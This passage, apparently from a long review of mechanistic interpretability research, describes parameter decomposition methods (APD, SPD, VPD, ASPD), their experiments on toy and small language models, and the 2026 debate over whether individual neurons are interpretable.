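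The team was unsure whether the 100-function model really computed in superposition, and later work suggests that it did not. The evidence comes from Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, a study supervised by Stefan Heimersheim, one of the lead authors of the APD paper. The model embeds its inputs along random directions that overlap slightly. A residual connection carries them past the neurons to the output, and because of the overlap each output also picks up a little of every other input. The neurons' real task is therefore

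$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\sum_j M_{ij}x_j$$

where $M$ describes the mixing that they have to correct. A network that computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest would have a loss of 0.083 per feature. The trained model reached about 0.06, which had looked like evidence that it computed all 100.

Bhagat and colleagues found that this advantage depended on the mixing. When they removed $M$, the trained model no longer did better than 0.083, and for small amounts of mixing the loss fell almost in proportion to the amount. To check whether the mixing only helped the model learn a good solution, they also took a model trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing. The loss went straight back up to 0.083 or higher. They did not fully work out what the model does instead. APD's result still shows that it can separate weights that share neurons, but it is not evidence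 that APD can separate functions computed in superposition. Researchers later trained a network without the residual connection that computes all 100 functions about equally well, after they replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error.

### Does the sum prevent feature splitting?

Larger dictionaries can keep splitting latents even when a layer applies only one linear map. Braun and colleagues argued that parameter components cannot keep splitting in this way, because they have to sum to the layer's weights.

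The argument holds in a small example. Let the layer be the identity map in two dimensions, which returns every input unchanged, and let the inputs lie along three directions, $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, spaced 120 degrees apart. Suppose that a decomposition has one rank-one piece for each direction, and that each piece returns inputs along its direction unchanged. Each piece then has a trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) of 1, so their sum has a trace of 3. The identity has a trace of 2, so the three pieces cannot sum to it.

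But a fourth piece can make up the difference. If each of the first three is $v_iv_i^\top$, they sum to 1.5 times the identity, and a fourth piece of −0.5 times the identity makes the total correct. With $k$ = 1, APD's losses favour this false decomposition over the correct one, which is a single rank-two component. On the input $v_1$, the matching piece has the highest attribution and reproduces the output perfectly by itself, with a simplicity penalty of 1. The rank-two component has a penalty of 2.

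Braun and colleagues described a more extreme version of the same problem, in which someone takes a set of expert networks unrelated to the original's mechanisms and adds a final component equal to whatever the sum still lacks. To exclude such cases, they proposed a stricter definition, under which components count as inactive only if removing any combination of them, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged. APD's attributions only approximate this test. Requiring the components to sum to the original parameters therefore prevents splitting only if the method also checks what happens when inactive components are partly present.

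### From APD to SPD

The team acknowledged other weaknesses in APD. Every component is as large as the network, so in the worst case memory use grows with the square of the number of parameters. A network with a million weights could require storing a trillion numbers. The results depended heavily on settings such as $k$, and nobody would know the right value of $k$ for a realistic network. Gradient attributions are only first-order estimates and can fail badly, for example when an attention head puts nearly all its attention on one position and small changes have no effect. APD also still favours mechanisms that lie within one layer, because it adds up ranks matrix by matrix, and the same computation can count as more complex when it is spread over two layers.

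Sharkey left Apollo for Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability, in the first half of 2025, and Bushnaq and Braun also moved there. That June, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, published a successor to APD, based largely on work they had done at Apollo. SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

$$W^l\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C}U^l_c\,(V^l_c)^\top$$

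For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a subcomponent takes 2,000 numbers to store, compared with a million for the same part of an unrestricted APD component. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. Because each subcomponent already has the lowest possible rank, SPD doesn't need a simplicity loss. Researchers can later group subcomponents that activate together into full components.

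SPD also drops both gradient attributions and $k$. Each subcomponent instead has its own very small network, which predicts a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 from how strongly the current activations match the direction $V_c$. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number

$$m_c=g_c(x)+(1-g_c(x))\,r_c$$

with $r_c$ drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. One with an importance of 0.95 may lose up to 5% of its strength, and one with an importance of 0 may end up anywhere between absent and fully present. The reconstruction loss penalises any difference between the output of this randomly weakened network and the original output. A second version of the loss does the same with only one layer weakened at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. The last term pushes the importance values down:

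$$L_{\text{importance}}=\sum_{l,c}|g^l_c(x)|^p$$

A subcomponent can therefore keep a high importance only if weakening it would damage the output. Because the penalty applies to the importance values and not to the weights, the researchers expected less shrinkage.

This procedure exposes the false decomposition of the identity. On the input $v_1$, the leftover piece supposedly has no importance, so SPD sometimes leaves it near full strength while almost removing the pieces for $v_2$ and $v_3$. The output is then about half as long as it should be, and the loss rises.

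Bushnaq and colleagues ran nearly the same test by inserting an identity matrix into the middle of the pentagon model and a larger version of it. They gave SPD 20 subcomponents for each matrix of the smaller model. SPD used five for $W$ and two for the identity, and shrank the rest to almost zero. For the larger model, it used 40 for $W$ and 10 for the identity. APD failed on both models.

| Model | APD: similarity | APD: length ratio | SPD: similarity | SPD: length ratio |
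|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, with identity | Failed | Failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, with identity | Failed | Failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

SPD also changed the interpretation of the 100-function model. Like APD, it split the weights leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one for each input. APD had also split the weights leading out of the neurons into about 100 parts. SPD found 50 subcomponents there, many of them active even when there was only one input. The SPD paper concludes that these form a single component of rank 50, and argues that APD's split was wrong because $k$ was badly chosen. In the two-layer model, the large component spanned both layers. SPD also handled a three-layer model with 51 neurons and 102 functions, whereas APD had struggled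 with models deeper than two layers.

The weight on the importance penalty still needs careful tuning. If it is too low, several subcomponents split the computation for one input, and if it is too high, the importance values fall well below 1 and the reconstruction gets worse. The results for the deeper models also varied with the random starting point. Goodfire's announcement of the method, *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, acknowledged that SPD remained sensitive to its settings and required a non-trivial amount of compute. SPD still favours mechanisms within single layers. The researchers grouped the subcomponents by eye, which they could do only because they knew what the mechanisms should be, so larger networks would need an automatic method.

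Brianna Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey had proposed a rival approach, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, that April. It calculates how small changes to the weights would change the network's output relative to a baseline output, and learns low-rank directions in parameter space so that a few of them can reconstruct each of these gradients. Bushnaq and colleagues wrote that this method relies on local estimates, whereas SPD directly tests what happens when components are missing.

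### Small transformers

None of these toy models contained attention layers, which had been the hardest part of a language model for the Sparsify plan. In November 2025, two independent researchers extended SPD to attention layers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025). They pointed out that a subcomponent's importance can depend on other words in the text. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more than the first for what follows "manager". They therefore added a small attention network to the part of SPD that predicts importance.

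They tested this on a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. In each input sequence, a special token appeared at a random position and again at the end, and the model had to predict the token that had followed its first appearance. In the known solution, the first layer marks each token with the one before it, and the second layer finds the token that came after the special one and copies it. SPD recovered this solution using one subcomponent in each of five attention matrices and 11 in the sixth, which carries the identity of the copied token. Replacing all the weights with the active subcomponents hardly changed the model's output, but it noticeably changed the attention pattern in the first layer, which had a divergence of 0.385 from the original, compared with 0.002 in the second.

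Christensen and Smith also applied SPD to GPT-2 small, but on only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. With so little data, most of the network is inactive, and a decomposition can use the spare weights to build a new, smaller circuit instead of describing the existing one. To discourage this, they added losses computed with the weights replaced in only a random subset of layers at a time. SPD needed 96 active subcomponents for the two sentences. They called this a 99% reduction in size, but noted that an attention head with no active subcomponents still affects the output because it spreads its attention evenly.

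Two subcomponents in the first layer responded only to parts of Bryant's name, and another responded only to "Woods". Suppressing one athlete's directions in the original model made the correct sport much less likely for him and had little effect on the other athlete. After the edit for Woods, GPT-2 could still name him when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit had removed only the link from the athlete to the sport. The researchers took this as a sign that the network may store such facts as early as its first layer. They also tried the edits on 100 other synthetic facts to check that they had not just fitted one sentence. Even so, a decomposition trained on two sentences can't show which mechanisms GPT-2 uses across ordinary text.

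## Decomposing a language model, and the return to neurons, 2026

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (May 2026), Braun and colleagues extended parameter decomposition from toy models to a small but complete language model. Their method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and causal importance values. Its main additions are an adversary that picks the most damaging ablations and a penalty on how often each subcomponent is active.

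### Ablations chosen by an adversary

VPD still weakens subcomponents at random, as SPD does, but it also searches for the weakening that does the most damage. Each subcomponent's multiplier, or mask, $m_c$ has the same permitted range as in SPD, from the causal importance $g_c(x)$ to 1. The search uses gradient ascent to increase the difference $D$ between the original output and the output with the masked weights $\theta'(m)$:

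$$L_{\text{adversarial}}\approx\max_{m_c\in[g_c(x),\,1]}D\big(f(x,\theta),\,f(x,\theta'(m))\big)$$

Training then tries to make even this difference small.

Random masks can miss large errors because small errors tend to cancel. Suppose 1,000 subcomponents have an importance of zero, and half of them raise some output by 0.01 while the other half lower it by 0.01. At full strength, their effects cancel exactly. Random masks typically shift the output by about 0.09, but an adversary that removes the first half and keeps the second shifts it by 5.

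VPD requires that unimportant components be removable in any combination, which is stricter than requiring that they be removable all at once. If one component adds 1 to an output and another subtracts 1, removing both changes nothing, so the weaker test counts both as unimportant. Removing only one changes the output, so VPD has to count both as important. The weaker test would also accept Braun and colleagues' example of a lookup table, which has a separate made-up component for every training input. The stricter test rejects it because the unimportant components that stay on make the output wrong, as in the false decomposition of the identity map.

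The researchers also wanted explanations of the model's outputs on single inputs to add up to an explanation of the whole model. If one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains the output on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. This works only if the output on each input stays right when components that aren't needed for that input are included.

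The frequency penalty closes a loophole in the rank-one limit. Two mechanisms may read different directions but write to the same one, and their sum then still has rank one:

$$uv_1^\top+uv_2^\top=u(v_1+v_2)^\top$$

If no input needs both mechanisms, a single subcomponent could do both jobs with no added penalty. To discourage this, VPD makes the penalty grow slightly faster than activation frequency. With an exponent of 1.1, one subcomponent active on 20% of tokens incurs a penalty of 0.170, while two active on 10% each incur 0.159 in total, so training favours keeping the mechanisms in separate subcomponents. Braun and colleagues regard both the rank limit and the penalty as stand-ins for a general measure of how simple a computation is, which nobody has yet.

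### How much of the model the subcomponents recover

The researchers trained a model with four layers and 67 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters. MLP layers contain the model's neurons and process each position in the text separately. VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available but used only about 10,000, with an average of 205 active at each token position.

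A remainder term makes the subcomponents of each matrix sum exactly to the original weights. The researchers left this term out when they tested how well the subcomponents reproduce the model. They reported the results as pretraining compute recovered, the measure used in Greenblatt's bet.

| Subcomponents in the test | Prediction loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
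| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, weakened at random within the permitted range | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| All, multiplied by their importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A rise in loss of only 0.23, from 2.71 to 2.94, undoes 88% of the training. Bushnaq had warned in 2024 that the same rise matters more when the loss is lower, so going from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0.

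The 82% figure is above the 75% in Greenblatt's bet, but it doesn't meet his terms. With every subcomponent at full strength, the test only measures how closely their sum matches the original weights. The 8 to 12% in the last three rows is more relevant, because the model there runs mainly on what VPD marks as important. But the bet was about explanations that people can understand, and even those figures don't measure that. Each subcomponent is still a pair of vectors with hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody replaced it with a description in words. The only comparable published figure that Braun and colleagues knew of was 10%, for an SAE with 16 million latents at a single layer of GPT-4. VPD replaced every layer, but in a far smaller model.

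The adversary did much more damage than random ablation. After 20 steps of its search, the divergence from the original output was 0.83. It rose to 3.84 after 80 steps and 25 after 160, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter a great deal. Braun and colleagues wanted more robustness than this, but not total robustness. An adversary can also exploit harmless noise in unused parts of a network, as in the example of the 1,000 subcomponents, and a method that ruled this out would reject decompositions that seem valid. They suggested requiring robustness to the ablations researchers might realistically perform. They could not say how much robustness is needed before explanations of single inputs can be combined.

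### Comparison with transcoders

The researchers also compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers with each method's reconstruction. For the same number of active parts, VPD raised the prediction loss less, under three ways of counting them. However, the test favoured VPD, because VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train to reproduce each layer's activations. When the researchers matched the training objectives, this advantage disappeared, though VPD still did better on measures it had not trained on.

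To compare interpretability, researchers showed a language model several texts that activate a subcomponent or latent and one that does not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

The result on feature splitting favours VPD more clearly. The researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available. The number in use, the sparsity and the accuracy all stayed about the same, whereas the transcoders split their latents when given larger dictionaries. The argument about removing components in any combination predicts this behaviour, and here it appeared in a model whose mechanisms nobody knew in advance.

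### Attention, circuits and an edit

Attention layers compare a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions to determine how much information each earlier position contributes. In the model's second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both active on nearly every token, together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention. With a different key subcomponent, the same query subcomponent directs attention to earlier commas, full stops and line breaks. VPD can therefore describe a function that several heads share and separate the functions within one head. Some of these mechanisms are crude. For example, a pair that detects phrases like "it is" also responds when the "it" belongs to an unrelated earlier sentence.

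Braun and colleagues traced how subcomponents in different layers combine on single prompts. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They first looked for a minimal set of subcomponents that produces this prediction, without using an adversary, and found six. Four carry information about the princess's sex to the next position through the last attention layer. The other two respond to "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six active, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. The same six work for "The lady lost her crown".

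The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", but they are not the whole mechanism, because they don't suppress the parts of the network that would predict something else. When an adversary chose how much of the other subcomponents to leave in, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 subcomponents. Adversarially ablating the rest lowered the probability only to 0.443, but the drop shows that even this larger set is missing something. The researchers suspect that many published circuits are incomplete in the same way, because the usual tests remove everything outside the circuit at once.

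They interpreted only the strongest paths among the 150. Their graphs also show only how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular prompt, and nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone. VPD has therefore not yet produced the decompiled network that Sparsify called for.

As a practical test, the researchers manually edited a subcomponent that activates on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed its output direction to favour the letter "o", and the model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. For comparison, they trained LoRAs, which are small low-rank corrections to a weight matrix, to produce the same behaviour. A LoRA trained on 10 examples caused less unwanted change in the surrounding text than the manual edit, but more across the dataset as a whole. One trained on 947 examples did better than the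 manual edit on both measures. The researchers acknowledged that they had picked a favourable task, but this was also the first editing technique they had tried. The edit shows that a subcomponent's label can guide a change to the model.

### Tests on larger models

In the October version of the paper, Braun and colleagues still listed larger models and greater robustness as future work. By then an outside group, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), had tried VPD on larger models, one weight matrix at a time. Their paper, *Weights Read and Write Features*, compares VPD with their own method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD). ASPD trains a sparse code on the model's activations and uses each latent to switch one rank-one piece of the matrix on or off. It then trains the active pieces to reproduce that matrix's own output.

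They used a similar odd-one-out test, with a chance score of 0.2. They also deleted the components with the strongest estimated effect on a chosen feature, and measured how precisely this affected the feature compared with deleting the same number of random components. A ratio of 1 means the selected components did no better than random ones.

| Model | VPD: odd one out | ASPD: odd one out | VPD: edit ratio | ASPD: edit ratio |
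|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 6.7 |

VPD's subcomponents were thus close to uninterpretable in the two larger models. Cao and colleagues attribute part of the difference to VPD's training signal, which has to pass back from the final output through all the later layers. Adding a local loss to VPD improved its odd-one-out scores, but only to about 0.25 on the larger models. Cao and colleagues ran this comparison and also designed the rival method, ASPD. Neither test measures whether inactive components can be removed in any combination, and ASPD leaves out the losses VPD uses to train for this. ASPD's sparse code also brings back much of dictionary learning, and Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach. The results are the most direct evidence so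 far on whether VPD works at this scale, and they are discouraging, though they do not rule out a version that does.

### The case for reading neurons directly

Sparsify and parameter decomposition both assume that a network's own neurons are poor units of explanation. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already challenged this assumption in January 2026, reporting in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs. In the autumn, several researchers went further and argued that most neurons are interpretable as they are. Some of them worked at Goodfire, where Sharkey's team had developed VPD.

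In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October, Nick Cammarata disputes the premise that superposition makes neurons polysemantic. He had helped produce the original evidence, much of which came from an image network called InceptionV1, and he now attributes the polysemanticity to that network's design. He reports that with ordinary architectural improvements and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than the mixtures of unrelated concepts that superposition would predict.

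Cammarata's evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimates that about 90% of these sides have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He thinks much of the remaining variety comes from neurons extending their original job. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He warns that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single job. A generous enough definition of a job could classify many polysemantic neurons as having one broad job.

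Goodfire's companion paper of 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), tested whether short descriptions of neurons can predict what the neurons do. This challenges Sharkey's objection that neurons need overly long descriptions. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which neurons caused them and which neurons used them. Most neurons had either a single role or one that was far more important than the others.

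AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time, but the model only had to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, which is fairly easy. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing the strong activations could have repaired. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and the descriptions are less precise for weaker activations.

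The third study came from Anthropic's fellowship programme. On 23 November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argued in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that researchers had paid too much attention to what makes a neuron fire and too little to what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in response to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, so it looks polysemantic if judged only by what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent related concepts.

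Shone and Dunlap (2026) also tested practical uses in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They found that selected neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Practical uses were becoming a priority at Anthropic too. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that its interpretability team had shifted over the past year from fully decomposing models towards work that could help with safety within 18 months.

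The neuron studies challenge a premise of parameter decomposition, that researchers have to learn a new set of parts before they can explain a network. The challenge applies most directly to MLP layers, and VPD's results on attention heads do not depend on whether MLP neurons are interpretable. Cammarata also objects to studying a second, trained model in place of the original. That objection is stronger against SAEs than against VPD, because VPD's subcomponents and the remainder sum to the original weights.

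Critics questioned how far the neuron results generalise. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) pointed out that interpretability matters most where a model behaves unexpectedly, and asked for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested the claim about sparsity on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The study also found that Goodfire's figure leaves out the "shared expert", an MLP that processes every token. With it included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. This does not show that the neurons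 are hard to interpret, but Sharkey's standard also counts the number of parts, and a description with 286,000 parts for one token is very long.

Another group at Anthropic had defended the older view in August. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) argued that neurons are polysemantic and that finding the right features would not be enough to make the weights readable. Features have to interact through a vector with fewer dimensions than there are features, so some of the weights between them are only interference. Two features may appear strongly connected even though they never occur together.

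Linda Linsefors, a co-author of the VPD paper, takes a position between the two in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026). She expects superposition in the residual stream, the vector through which layers pass information to one another, but not in the MLP neurons. One of her reasons is that VPD found fewer MLP subcomponents in use than the model has MLP neurons. The model has 12,288 MLP neurons, and about 10,000 subcomponents are in use across all its matrices, including attention. If the MLP layers computed many more functions than they have neurons, VPD should have found more MLP subcomponents than neurons. This evidence is only suggestive, because the subcomponents VPD marks as important recover only about a tenth of the model's training compute, and the decomposition may have missed some mechanisms.
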